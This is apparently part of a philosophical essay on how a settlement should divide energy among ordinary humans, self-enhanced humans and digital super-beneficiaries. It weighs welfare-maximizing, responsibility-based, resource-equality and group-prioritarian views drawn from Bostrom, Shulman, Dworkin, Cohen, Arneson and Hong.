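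This simple calculation treats every year as equally valuable. Chappell doubts that lifetime welfare works that way. He thinks it would be irrational to give up 50 guaranteed extra years for an even chance of 100 years or instant death, perhaps because people can complete their most important projects within a normal lifespan. Bostrom counts extra years for less in his fuller models and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

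In *full speed ahead*, Häggström remarks that the focus on people alive today is uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the future. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a risk of extinction far below the 97% figure, and might see more value in creating new minds.

Person-affecting views offer clearer support for enhancing people than for giving enhanced people a larger share. If Tomas's larger share comes out of Ruth's, she is worse off, and her loss counts as much as it did before he was enhanced.

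### Enhancing people or replacing them

A maximizer gives no special priority to people who already exist. Suppose the settlement can support only one more super-beneficiary, and it can either enhance Tomas or let a new mind with the same capacity take his place. If both options use the same amount of energy and produce the same welfare, the maximizer has no preference between them. If enhancing Tomas takes 400 units of energy and building the mind takes 100, the maximizer builds the mind and has 300 units left over.

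The costs may well differ in that direction. Shulman and Bostrom expect that greatly improving a biological human's balance of pleasure and pain could require brain surgery or elaborate drug treatment, which may be expensive or impossible at first. Designers of a new mind could build the improvement in from the start. If a digital mind with constant returns is already running, enhancing Tomas adds nothing to total welfare, so whatever the settlement spends on it is a loss. A welfarist who would give the enhanced Tomas an equal claim might therefore oppose paying for his enhancement.

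Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, extends this reasoning to replacing humanity. Most people agree that it would be wrong to harm future generations greatly for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those future people will be. Shiller argues that we should then also be willing to benefit future generations greatly at a small cost to ourselves. He concludes that if artificial beings could live much better lives and use the same resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange for them to succeed us. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines people having artificial progeny instead of children, or each generation being much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether this would be a duty or just a good thing to do.

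Shiller argues for replacement partly on the grounds that humans age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly, while their artificial successors need not. Enhancement might remove the same flaws from humans. If it removed all of them, replacement's only remaining advantage would be its lower cost, and Shiller's own principle gives weight to harms to people living now. A person who wants to go on living, or who would grieve for the end of humanity, would consider replacement a serious harm.

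The maximizer's indifference invites an old complaint, that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for well-being. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article in an online guide to utilitarianism, illustrates the complaint with Connie, who has to choose which person to save and feels as if she is choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. The article cites Chappell's reply that utilitarians can value each individual for their own sake, not just as a means to a larger total.

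On that view, a utilitarian who chose the new mind would have reason to regret losing Tomas in particular. But the choice would be the same, because valuing two individuals separately does not make one of them count for more. To prefer Tomas when the totals are equal, a welfarist would have to give his welfare extra weight because it is his. That would mean giving up the premise that a unit of welfare is worth the same in any life, and Tomas relied on that premise when he asked the settlement to ignore how he got his capacity.

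## The view that people should bear the cost of capacities they choose to cultivate

Ruth could accept that Tomas matters as much as the digital mind does and still refuse to give him extra energy for his altered brain. She might say that he chose to change, and that if his new brain could make good use of more energy, he should find it within the share he already had. Philosophers have debated this kind of complaint since the early 1980s, but they were writing about people who acquire a taste for fine wine or photography, not about enhancement. Whether their arguments work against Tomas is an open question.

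In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagined a wealthy man deciding how to divide his estate among his children. One is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to enter politics, one is a poet with humble needs, and one sculpts in costly materials. If he wants them all to be equally well off, he should leave extra money to both the blind child and the playboy, though most people would think this fair only for the blind child. Dworkin thought the politician's and the sculptor's claims fell somewhere between those two. An egalitarian therefore has to explain how society can help people with disabilities without also subsidizing "champagne tastes".

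In a 1982 essay quoted in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989), John Rawls imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is "distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes". He thought the second had no claim to a larger income, because people help form their own preferences and can take responsibility for them. In his view, compensating the second person would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

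Cohen agreed about the wine but saw a problem in Rawls's reasoning. Rawls had argued elsewhere that society should not reward extra effort, because people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on their natural gifts and nobody can separate the merit from the luck. Cohen asked why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, while people who are partly responsible for an expensive taste should pay its full cost. Tomas could make the same complaint if his alteration had taken years of hard training. It would be hard to justify giving him no credit for that work while making him bear the full cost of his choice.

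A partial charge would be more consistent. When Tomas and the digital mind shared 100 units in proportion to their capacities, raising his capacity from 1 to 9 raised his share from 10 units to 50. If only half of that increase counted, his share would be based on a capacity of 5, and he would get about 36 units.

### Louis and his plovers' eggs

Dworkin's best-known example is Louis, who trains himself to like ancient claret and plovers' eggs and then needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare. As Kaplow notes, Dworkin stipulated that Louis is trying to make his life better. But *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) quotes Dworkin as saying that acting so deliberately in his own interests makes Louis's claim, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked.

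Dworkin's own reason for refusing Louis was that Louis would be taking more than his fair share of resources, where a fair share does not depend on how much welfare anyone gets from it. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, explains that on Dworkin's theory people can complain only about things they themselves regard as disadvantages. Louis would not trade his tastes for cheaper ones because he thinks his life would be worse without them. He therefore cannot in good faith call them a handicap, and he has to bear their cost even if he did not cause himself to have them.

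Dworkin concluded that egalitarians should try to equalize resources instead of welfare. Two other philosophers thought he had drawn the wrong lesson from Louis, and that the important fact about him was that he had a choice.

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) kept welfare as the measure but proposed to equalize people's chances of getting it. Each person who reaches adulthood faces a tree of possible decisions, and each path through the tree leads to a life with some expected level of welfare. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best path offers the same expected welfare, everyone's second-best path does too, and so on. Some people are worse at finding or following a good path, and Arneson held that society should also compensate for those differences unless people are responsible for them.

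Once opportunities are equal, Arneson sees no injustice in inequalities that result from people's own choices. One person might lose a high-stakes gamble, another might sacrifice his own interests to help save the whales, and a third might cultivate an expensive preference no better founded than his old one. They may have done nothing wrong, but other people do not have to compensate them.

Cohen made a similar distinction between choice and luck. When someone is at a disadvantage, he asks whether the person could have avoided it or could overcome it now. Louis could have avoided his, so he gets no special allowance. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and hates fishing, which he can. His friend Fred loves fishing and lives happily on the same income. Dworkin would do nothing for Paul, who can afford to fish as easily as Fred can, but Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because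 Paul could not help his tastes. Cohen did not blame people like Louis for developing their tastes, but he thought it was "nobody else's business to pick up the tab".

### Jude and the bullfights

Cohen also thought that welfare was too narrow a measure. He argued that a man who cannot walk should get a wheelchair even if he is already happy. A man who can move his arms but suffers severe pain afterwards should also get an expensive painkiller, even though he lacks no physical ability. Cohen therefore proposed equal access to "advantage", which includes both resources and welfare.

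The proposal matters most for people who get a lot of welfare from few resources, such as Jude, another of Dworkin's characters. Jude has very modest desires at first. Then he reads Hemingway and cultivates a wish to watch bullfights, so he needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, though still less than other people do. Cohen says Jude has "cheap expensive tastes".

Suppose most people need 50 units of resources for an average life, while Jude used to need 20 and now needs 35. If society equalizes opportunities for welfare, it gives him 20, because he could have suppressed his interest in bullfighting without much difficulty. He then has less than half of what others have, and his life is below average because he needs 35. If society equalizes resources, it gives him 50, and he lives better than anyone else.

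Cohen rejected both answers. He saw no clear injustice in letting Jude have the money to travel to Spain, since Jude would still have fewer resources than other people and no more welfare. But he thought Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than the normal stipend because of his "fortunate high ability to get welfare out of resources". On the invented numbers, Jude's share would be between 35 and 50. Cohen gave no formula, and he was uneasy about the result because it required combining two kinds of advantage that he had no common scale for.

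A super-beneficiary is an extreme version of Jude, though Cohen was not writing about digital minds. It did nothing to acquire its high ability, so on Cohen's reasoning it should get less than the normal share, whereas welfare-based allocation would give it more than that share.

The enhanced Tomas has a better case for keeping the normal share, because he chose his ability and Cohen held that genuine choice excuses inequalities that would otherwise be unjust. This applies only if Ruth could have had the same alteration and declined it. If she could not afford it, or her brain would not tolerate it, then Tomas was partly lucky and should accept a deduction too. Cohen's principle would not give him more than the normal share in either case.

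### The same cost for a larger gain

Louis asks for more resources because he has become worse at turning them into welfare and would otherwise be worse off than everyone else. Tomas asks for more because he has become better at it, though he would do well even on his old share.

In the settlement described earlier, a thousand people share 50,000 units of energy, and each person's welfare is the square root of the energy they receive. Suppose one of them, Louis, halves his capacity. To keep everyone equally well off, the settlement has to raise his share from 50 units to 199. Now suppose that Louis keeps his full capacity and Tomas doubles his own. As before, the rule that maximizes total welfare gives Tomas 199 units too.

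| | Louis | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capacity | Halved | Doubled |
| Rule that favours him | Equal welfare | Largest total welfare |
| Energy he receives | 199 | 199 |
| Welfare the other 999 lose between them | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Welfare he gains from the extra energy | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Ruth loses the same amount in either case. If she objects to having to give something up for someone else's project, her objection applies to both men, but if she objects that the energy is wasted, it applies only to Louis.

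Cohen's objection was mainly about who pays. He thought it would be a form of exploitation to make others cover the extra costs of customers who shop at an expensive London store because they can't be bothered to walk to a street market. He also denied that greater total welfare could make a distribution more equal. Society might refuse costly treatment to people with kidney failure to keep everyone else's welfare high, but it would not be treating those patients as equals. Cohen did allow other values to limit equality, so someone who accepted his view could agree that the transfer to Tomas is unfair to Ruth and still think the gain large enough to justify it.

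Most of the gain from Tomas's alteration does not depend on giving him a larger share. The alteration raises total welfare by 7.1 even if he keeps his 50 units, because he gets twice as much out of them. Moving another 149 units to him adds only 3.5. Holding him to his old share would therefore keep two-thirds of the benefit and still leave him twice as well off as anyone else. Under the same rule, Louis would have half the welfare of his neighbours, so it is much less harsh to refuse extra resources to people who make a choice like Tomas's. This would change if most of the benefit depended on extra energy, as it might for someone whose alteration only stopped him from losing interest in things that took more energy than his share provided.

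A more basic difference is that Arneson and Cohen were asking when society should make up a shortfall, and Tomas has none. Under their theories, he would have no claim to extra energy even if he had been born with his new capacity. His choice to acquire it matters only under a rule that gives larger shares to beings who gain more from them but makes an exception for capacities they chose to acquire.

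A defender of that exception also has to say whose energy Tomas would be taking, because under pure welfare-based allocation Ruth has no prior right to her 50 units. Dworkin thought it would be very hard to explain what is wrong with Louis's demand without an independent idea of a fair share. Cohen replied that equal opportunity supplies one. A similar approach might work here, with the settlement basing shares on the capacities people have when they reach adulthood and leaving them to support any later changes from their own shares. Ruth's share would then be hers, in the sense that Tomas could not reduce it by altering himself.

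### When the discount helps the digital mind

Digital minds have their capacities from the start, which is a problem for this solution. Suppose Ruth, Tomas and a digital mind share 100 units in proportion to their capacities. Ruth's capacity is 1, the mind's is 9, and Tomas has raised his from 1 to 9.

| | Ruth | Tomas | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas's added capacity counts | 5 | 47 | 47 |
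| Tomas's added capacity does not count | 9 | 9 | 82 |

If the allocation ignores capacities people chose to cultivate, Tomas loses 38 units. About nine-tenths of them go to the digital mind, and Ruth, who raised the objection, gets only 4. If returns were constant, she would get nothing, and the mind would take everything Tomas had hoped to share. A rule meant to protect people from each other's choices would mostly benefit the being with the largest claim.

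The mind did not choose its capacity, though some people will reply that the capacity was still chosen, by a designer. Cohen thought that someone who likes plovers' eggs only because they were served at home in childhood is unlucky to have such an expensive taste, and the mind is in much the same position with respect to its designer.

The settlement could instead take the mind's extra energy out of the designer's share. That fits the principle that people should bear the cost of what they choose, and it would protect Ruth for as long as the designer could supply the energy. But few designers could supply 82 units, and some would be dead or bankrupt. Either the mind would then have to go without the energy or Ruth would have to give some up, though neither of them chose the mind's design.

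Cohen's treatment of Jude suggests a different reply. If luck should not determine who gets what, the mind should not get a larger share just because its designer was generous. But if people should also bear the consequences of their own choices, then neither chosen nor unchosen capacity can earn anyone a larger share. Accepting both claims therefore means rejecting welfare-based allocation entirely.

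Dworkin's view also removes the difference between Tomas and the mind. He cared about whether people value their tastes, regardless of how they acquired them. Tomas and the mind presumably both value their capacity for well-being and would refuse to give it up, so neither could cite it as a reason for needing more.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon doubted that choice matters here at all. In passages that Cohen quotes, he pointed out that the same intense interest might come from a conscious decision or from a series of chance encounters, and he thought other people's duty to help satisfy it was the same either way. That duty depends on how important the interest is from an objective point of view. Even if a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, his claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat. On this view, Ruth's need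 for warmth could come before the extra pleasures of both Tomas and the mind, however intense.

Cohen disagreed that choice is irrelevant. He imagined two people with the same expensive interest that neither can now get rid of. One developed it deliberately, knowing what it would cost, and the other acquired it unknowingly. He thought the second had a stronger claim to assistance. That seems right about people who need help, but it does not show that the mind is entitled to 82 units because of its luck.

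### Choices under pressure

Tomas might say that he had no real choice. Before the digital mind arrived, he and Ruth had 50 units each. Afterwards they had 9 each, and only his alteration brought him back up to 47.

Both Arneson and Cohen leave room for this defence. Arneson holds people responsible for their choices only if they started with equal opportunities, and Tomas could not have had as good a life as the mind's without altering himself. Cohen thought that a choice can be more or less genuine. For example, the more someone knew about the consequences, the less cause they have for complaint. Pressure could plausibly work in the same way, so that more of a person's new capacity would count if he altered himself to avoid destitution than if he did it to get ahead.

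The defence covers only part of Tomas's gain. He gains 38 units from having his new capacity counted, and 34 of them come from the mind, whose arrival took away most of his share. The other 4 come from Ruth, who lost just as much as he did when the mind arrived and has done nothing to him. His excuse gives her no reason to accept a further loss. The settlement could guarantee Ruth her 9 units and divide the other 91 equally between Tomas and the mind.

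Any rule of this kind depends on people being able to choose freely. Arneson conceded that if hard determinism is true, and nobody is responsible for what they do, equal opportunity for welfare is no different from equal welfare. Tomas's new capacity would then be as unchosen as the mind's, and there would be nothing to discount. Cohen accepted that political philosophy might be deeply caught up in the problem of free will, but he called that "just tough luck" and no reason to abandon the argument. He hoped that treating genuine choice as a matter of degree would make the theory less dependent on metaphysics.

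### Choosing for good reasons

Cohen later changed his mind about some chosen tastes. Knight describes the revision, which Cohen published in 2004, and criticizes it.

Cohen partly clarified his view by saying that what matters is whether people are responsible for the expense of a taste, not only for the taste itself. In Knight's example, Steve teaches himself to prefer steak to hamburger when both cost £2. Steak later rises to £10, which he could not have foreseen. Steve chose his taste, but its becoming expensive was bad luck, so he still has a claim to help. By the same reasoning, someone who enhanced himself while energy was plentiful, and had no reason to expect a shortage, did not choose to burden anybody. This reasoning does not cover Tomas, who altered himself when energy was already short.

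Ruth can use this point too. She has ordinary human needs, which became expensive only when digital minds began to compete for the same energy. Arneson makes a similar argument about two tribes that use different cactus products in their religious ceremonies. He thinks that if the price of one product suddenly rises, the tribe that depends on it can fairly ask for a larger subsidy while remaining fully committed to its religion. Ruth can likewise ask for help without having to wish she were less human.

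In the other part of the revision, Cohen actually changed his view. He distinguished tastes that express a judgement about value from "brute" tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke. He now thought it unreasonable to expect people not to develop an expensive taste that they believe is worth having. Making them bear the cost would require them "to accept an alienation from what is deep in them".

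Tomas may well believe that deeper joy makes a life better. If so, Cohen's revised view would excuse his choice. The view concerns people who fall short, so it still would not give him a larger share, but it would weaken the case for treating his capacity differently because he chose it.

Knight objects that the exception covers nearly everything. Suppose Jerry lets dice decide what he drinks, and he acquires a taste for Diet Coke as a result. He had no view about the drink, but he believed in living by the dice, and refusing it would have meant acting against that belief. Even a person who tries something out of curiosity is acting on a judgement that it is worth trying. The exception then excludes only people who act on pure impulse, and it seems odd to make them pay for their tastes when more thoughtful people do not have to. Knight concludes that Cohen's revised view either draws an arbitrary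 line or comes close to equality of welfare, which would require subsidizing Louis after all.

The objection is even stronger for enhancement, because hardly anyone would have their brain rebuilt without thinking about it first, whereas someone might pick up a taste for a soft drink that way. If acting on one's values were always an excuse, a rule against counting chosen capacity would apply to almost nobody.

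Knight instead treats people's values as something that may reduce their responsibility, to a degree that depends on the case. He would ask where the conviction came from, whether the person knew what they would give up by acting on it, and how other people with similar convictions behave. The answers could distinguish Tomas from someone raised in a community that regarded enhancement as a sacred duty. His approach also allows for some people finding it agonizing to go against their values while others find it easy.

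Tomas may also have altered himself mainly to get more energy. Cohen's 1989 article suggests how to deal with this. Cohen thought that a man whose religion requires him to build a monument that happens to be expensive might have some claim to public help. The claim would lapse if the religion required the monument because it was expensive, since the man would not want to be rid of the cost. Similarly, someone who wants deeper joy for its own sake should be pleased if it needs no extra energy. The settlement could test Tomas's motive by offering him the alteration on condition that his share stays the same. He would be better off even on his old share, so he would have good reason to accept unless the larger share was his aim.

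### Enhanced children and reversible changes

Suppose Tomas has a daughter who is born with the capacity he had to acquire. She did not choose it, and neither Arneson nor Cohen would hold her responsible for her parents' decisions. Arneson counts people's choices only from adulthood. Similarly, according to a Stanford guide to equal opportunity, children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that preference, at least up to a certain age.

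A rule that ignored only chosen capacity would therefore count all of her capacity. If she took her father's place beside Ruth and the mind, she would get 47 units where he got 9, although she and her father gain the same amount from each unit. Parents could use enhancement to increase their children's shares, though not their own.

Charging Tomas for his daughter's capacity raises the same difficulties as charging the designer of a digital mind, and she would probably suffer if he became poor. Cohen's reasoning about Jude offers a better solution. The daughter's capacity is good luck, so she could receive less than the normal share and still live very well. Cohen recognized that people might object that correcting for the luck of being born into a rich family would undermine the family. That objection has less force here, because the settlement would not have to interfere with what parents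 do for their children, only stop giving the children more energy as a result.

Her position might change at 18 if she could then have the enhancement reversed. Arneson distinguishes two ways people might be responsible for their preferences. They might have formed them entirely through factors within their control, which he thinks is never true, or they might be able to change them now, with some sacrifice. In the second case, he thinks society may still owe them compensation, at least until they could become as well off as others by taking suitable steps to adapt. Cohen similarly imagined offering someone free, painless therapy to cure an expensive taste. Equality requires that he get the therapy if he wants it, but if he refuses, his taste looks much more like a choice.

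By that standard, a digital mind might also be choosing its capacity. Changing a software setting could be far easier than reversing brain surgery. If the mind can turn its capacity down but declines to, its refusal is a choice in the same sense as the daughter's, and it loses the advantage it had over Tomas.

However, giving up a capacity for well-being is a greater sacrifice than giving up a taste for claret. Louis might be just as happy with beer once he had learned to like it. In the settlement of a thousand people, Tomas would lose half his welfare if he returned to his old capacity, even if he kept the same 50 units of energy. Knight points out that even an unwanted expensive taste usually takes time and trouble to unlearn, and giving up an enhancement that its owner values would be far harder. It would be unreasonable to demand this sacrifice of Tomas, his daughter or the mind. Nobody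 else would gain from it either, provided that the three could keep their capacities without receiving larger shares.

Whether the change can be reversed matters more for the version of Tomas who made himself dependent on energy and suffers at −10 without it. If a cheap cure exists, he has no good reason to ask for energy instead. If none exists, he is like the first of Cohen's two people, who deliberately developed an expensive interest and now can't get rid of it. Cohen thought we might say charity requires us to help such a person, but that it would be much harder to say justice does. Ruth could still give Tomas enough energy to end his suffering, but he could not demand it from her as his fair share.

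## The view that shares should not follow individual capacity

If no capacity, chosen or unchosen, should earn anyone a larger share, the settlement needs another way to divide its energy. The proposals range from equal shares to a bargain between humans and digital minds. Under all of them, people still have some reason to enhance themselves, but often not the reason Tomas had.

### Equal resources

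Dworkin proposed equality of resources instead of equal welfare, and explained it by imagining an auction in which everyone starts with the same purchasing power and bids for the goods they want. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Equality* (2017), shares are equal when nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's, which Dworkin called the envy test. The price of each good depends on how much other people want it, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan can be worth as much as a large farm in Wyoming.

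If Tomas makes all his pleasures and pains nine times as intense, his choices don't change, so he makes the same bids and Ruth's bundle stays the same. He keeps whatever he gains from his own share.

An enhancement that changes what Tomas wants can affect Ruth, though. Suppose they each have 100 tokens to bid for 90 units of energy and 90 plots of land. Ruth spends 80 tokens on energy and Tomas spends 50, so she gets 55 units and he gets 35. Tomas then alters himself to get more out of energy and starts bidding 80 tokens for it. Now they get 45 units each. Ruth has lost ten units of energy but gets more land, which has become cheaper. On Dworkin's theory she has no complaint, because an equal share always depends on what other people want.

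Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", terms quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). Shares may depend on people's choices, such as investing instead of consuming, but not on what they happened to be born with. He therefore added insurance to the auction. People can insure against future bad luck, but not against a disability they already have at birth. For those cases, Dworkin asked how much cover the average person would have bought if nobody knew who had the condition. The state would collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to people with the condition.

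Applied to digital minds, the insurance could make shares depend on capacity again. Someone might have an equal chance of turning out to be Ruth, with a capacity of 1, or the digital mind, with a capacity of 9. If welfare follows the logarithmic formula and this person wants only to maximize expected welfare, they will choose 10 units for Ruth and 90 for the mind, as a utilitarian would. Someone who mostly fears ending up as Ruth in a cold house would choose the opposite policy. Neither policy helps Tomas, because insurance covers luck and he chose his capacity.

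### A basic income

Equal shares protect Ruth less well when the number of claimants can grow quickly. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a state uses taxes to fund a universal basic income to offset unemployment caused by advanced AI. It could pay everyone an equal stipend or give the money first to whoever can get the most life out of it.

Suppose the settlement has 1,000 human residents and can pay each year to support 2,000 humans for a year. A digital mind costs 1/120 as much to keep alive as a human, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. The table shows how long each human could live on a year's payments, with a small digital population and a large one.

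| Rule for payments | 9,000 digital minds | 240,000 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same amount | 73 days | 3 days |
| The money goes where it buys the most life | The whole year | No time at all |
| Everyone gets the same length of life | The whole year | 8 months |

With 9,000 digital minds, the equal stipend kills people because it gives each human only a fifth of what they need to live, while each digital mind gets 24 times what it needs. Paying by benefit keeps all the digital minds alive for what it costs to keep 75 humans alive, which leaves plenty for everyone else. The outcome that worries Shulman and Bostrom occurs once there are enough digital minds to use up the whole budget. It would also occur with only 9,000 if they could spend the extra money on thinking faster and the settlement counted this as more life.

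The last row is based on Mathers's reply that a state may pay humans more because they need more. This approach protects humans best when digital minds are numerous, but even then humans do not survive the year, because no way of dividing a fixed budget can provide enough for a population that grows without limit.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding this outcome would take some favouritism towards humans, limits on digital reproduction, or both. They admit that such limits would violate reproductive liberty if a state imposed them on humans as they are now. But they think that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by making would-be parents post a bond large enough to support their children. They add that a safety net open to digital minds would need such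 rules in the short run, whereas for humans the problem would arise only in the very long run.

An equal stipend does not depend on capacity, yet it could put Tomas under more pressure to change than welfare-based allocation does. With 240,000 digital minds, he can live on his stipend for three days. If he became an upload that cost as little to run as they do, he could live on it for almost the whole year. He could then increase his total income by copying himself, since each copy would have a claim to its own stipend. Under the rule that gives everyone the same length of life, becoming cheaper to run would gain him almost nothing, because nearly all the savings would go to other people.

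### A fixed split between humans and digital minds

The settlement could stop the two populations from competing by giving each a fixed share in advance. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) humans get 100% of resources
- (B) super-beneficiaries get 100%
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that a total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and that from an ordinary human perspective it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything. Digital minds could create so much wealth that even a ten-thousandth of it would vastly exceed what humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour making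 the split more likely at the expense of both other options, as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views and a way to avoid conflict.

The 90% figure is the weaker of the two estimates. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain how they reached it, and guesses that they rely on diminishing returns. The percentage depends heavily on how fast returns diminish, which is measured by n. Suppose that having everything would give each person ten billion times today's resources, so C would give them a million times today's resources. If n is 3/2, C provides 99.9% of the welfare people would gain under A. If welfare is logarithmic, C provides 60%, and if n is 1/2, only 1%. With constant returns, it provides just 0.01%. Under logarithmic welfare, humans would need to be 10^40 times as rich as today under A for C to reach 90%.

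Estimates for people today suggest that n is above 1, which supports Shulman and Bostrom, but they do not cover spending on anything like this scale. Mathers notes that Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* suggested that future humans might have new and expensive ways to reach very high well-being. He does not think the two papers flatly contradict each other, because both are tentative. Shulman and Bostrom expect that advanced AI could give people extreme longevity, "superhappiness" and, if they became uploads, much faster minds. People who lived longer or thought faster would have an obvious use for extra resources. *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (Ponthiere, 2024) defines a utility monster by how strongly its well-being responds to resources rather than by its total well-being. A human with constant returns and a high enough capacity would meet that definition.

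The 90% estimate therefore probably fails for humans who can use far more resources. But a low percentage can simply mean that the best option is extremely good, and these humans would not be badly off. With constant returns, Tomas would get a million times as much welfare under C as he gets from today's resources, although A would have given him ten thousand times more still.

Enhancement would also change how a utilitarian sees the split. If humans became as efficient as super-beneficiaries and neither had diminishing returns, A, B and C would all produce the same total welfare. Giving humans more would then involve no loss from an impartial point of view, and humans would also have a better reason to ask for it.

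It would weaken one of the arguments for protecting humans, though. Shulman and Bostrom compare humanity's privileges to the support that societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. That comparison fits Ruth but not an upload who lives on a 120th of her energy. He would need a different argument, such as one based on a promise made when the split was agreed.

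Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also suggest some minimum shares. The one they find easiest to defend is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming "posthuman". They also suggest that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people this comes to 0.0008%, less than a tenth of the share in C. Their most ambitious suggestion is that the humans alive at the time should control around 10%, a thousand times the share in C. Location could make such a compromise easier, because total utilitarians, who don't mind where or when welfare occurs, could take most of their share in distant galaxies, far in the future.

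None of these shares depends on how efficiently people use them. If humans also divide their part equally, Tomas has the same reason to enhance himself as under equal resources, and Ruth loses nothing if he does. If they divide it according to welfare, he could take her share by enhancing himself, so the split would protect humanity as a group but not Ruth.

### Giving priority to groups

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to justify a share for humanity on the basis of welfare alone. This is difficult because most welfare-only theories imply that it would be better to replace one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. The exchange raises both total and average welfare, and it still counts as an improvement if gains to the worse off have extra weight. Repeating it would eventually leave no humans, so anyone who considers each exchange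 an improvement must prefer a world without them.

Hong's solution is to give extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. To motivate this, Hong imagines a choice between saving 100 polar bears, who would get five units of well-being each, and building a mall that would give 1,000 people one unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but it would destroy all polar bear well-being, and many people would think that worse. The formula for two groups is:

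O(X) = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h))

Here x_s and x_h are the percentages of resources that super-beneficiaries and humans receive. The function w gives the total welfare each group gets from its share, and g converts that welfare into the group's contribution to O(X), the overall goodness of the outcome. Because g rises more slowly as a group's welfare increases, an extra unit of welfare adds more to O(X) when it goes to the group with less welfare.

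In Hong's example, super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from any resource as humans do, because the resources that support one human can support ten of them, each with 100 times the well-being. If g is a square root, the best division maximizes √(1000x_s) + √x_h, where x_s and x_h are the percentage shares of super-beneficiaries and humans. The best x_s is 1,000 times x_h, so humans get about 0.1%. If g is a logarithm, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, and each group gets half. Hong also notes that with a square root and a factor of 10,000, humans get 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But Shulman and Bostrom did not derive their figure from a formula, and Hong chose the square root for simplicity, so the match lends little support to either.

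The result ranges from 0.1% to a half, depending on g. It also depends on who belongs to which group, and enhanced humans create a problem for that grouping that Hong does not discuss.

Hong suggests that groups matter morally when membership helps explain very large differences in well-being. By that test, Tomas joins the super-beneficiaries once he can live as well as they do. But Hong adds that groups can remain distinct even when they are equally well off. Cantonese speakers in China are one example, and a human minority among digital minds with human-level well-being would be another. By that reasoning, Tomas might still be human because of his history and his ties to other people. Enhanced humans might also form a group of their own.

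The table shows the share left for people like Ruth in each case, assuming that enhanced humans become 1,000 times as efficient and that returns do not diminish within any group.

| Where enhanced humans belong | Share left for unenhanced humans if g is a square root | If g is a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| With the super-beneficiaries | 0.1% | 50% |
| With other humans | 0% | 0% |
| In a group of their own | 0.05% | 33% |

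The rule is meant to stop super-beneficiaries from crowding out humans, but if Tomas remains in the human group, Ruth and all the other humans get nothing. Hong adds up welfare within each group, at least for simplicity, so the best use of humanity's share is to give all of it to the most efficient member, Tomas. With a square root, his enhancement raises humanity's share from 0.1% to 50%, and he takes the whole increase along with everything the others had before.

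It matters a great deal here whether a group's welfare is a simple sum or gives priority to its worse-off members. Hong says the choice makes little difference, which may be true when everyone in a group is alike. But if the human group gave priority to individuals using a square root, Ruth would get one unit for every thousand that went to Tomas, while with a logarithm they would get equal amounts. Group prioritarianism therefore needs a second rule to protect people from members of their own group.

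Putting Tomas with the super-beneficiaries avoids this, but then a group's share does not depend on its size. If everyone except Ruth were enhanced and a logarithm applied, she would get half of all resources. Hong thinks that someone who claims priority as "a minority of one" is arguing in bad faith, but Ruth would be the last member of a group she did not invent.

Tomas's reason to enhance would depend on how many members each group had. Suppose there are a thousand humans and a million super-beneficiaries, and each group shares its resources equally. With a square root, Tomas would have about the same amount of energy in either group, so enhancement would multiply his welfare by about a thousand. With a logarithm, joining the larger group would cut his energy to a thousandth, so his greater efficiency would leave him no better off.

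If enhanced humans counted as a separate group, people might try to found new groups just to gain a share. Hong considers a related case in which rulers slightly oppress bald people so that they become a distinct group. Because g flattens out, two groups with 500 units of welfare each can count for more than one group with 1,000, so the formula seems to imply that the oppression made the world better. To block this, Hong holds that populations containing different groups cannot be compared, so creating a group never makes things better or worse. But once enhanced humans existed as a third group, they would still get a share under the formula, and Ruth's group would have less.

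### Giving every preference an equal say

Some methods avoid counting capacity by measuring it differently. People's choices do not reveal how intense their preferences are, so adding up different people's preferences requires choosing a common scale.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) study ways to choose the scale so that everyone has an equal say. They focus on weighing rival moral theories but think their arguments also apply to people. The best-known method, range normalization, scores everyone's worst option as 0 and their best as 1. They tentatively prefer variance normalization, which adjusts the scores so that everyone's are equally spread out across all the options.

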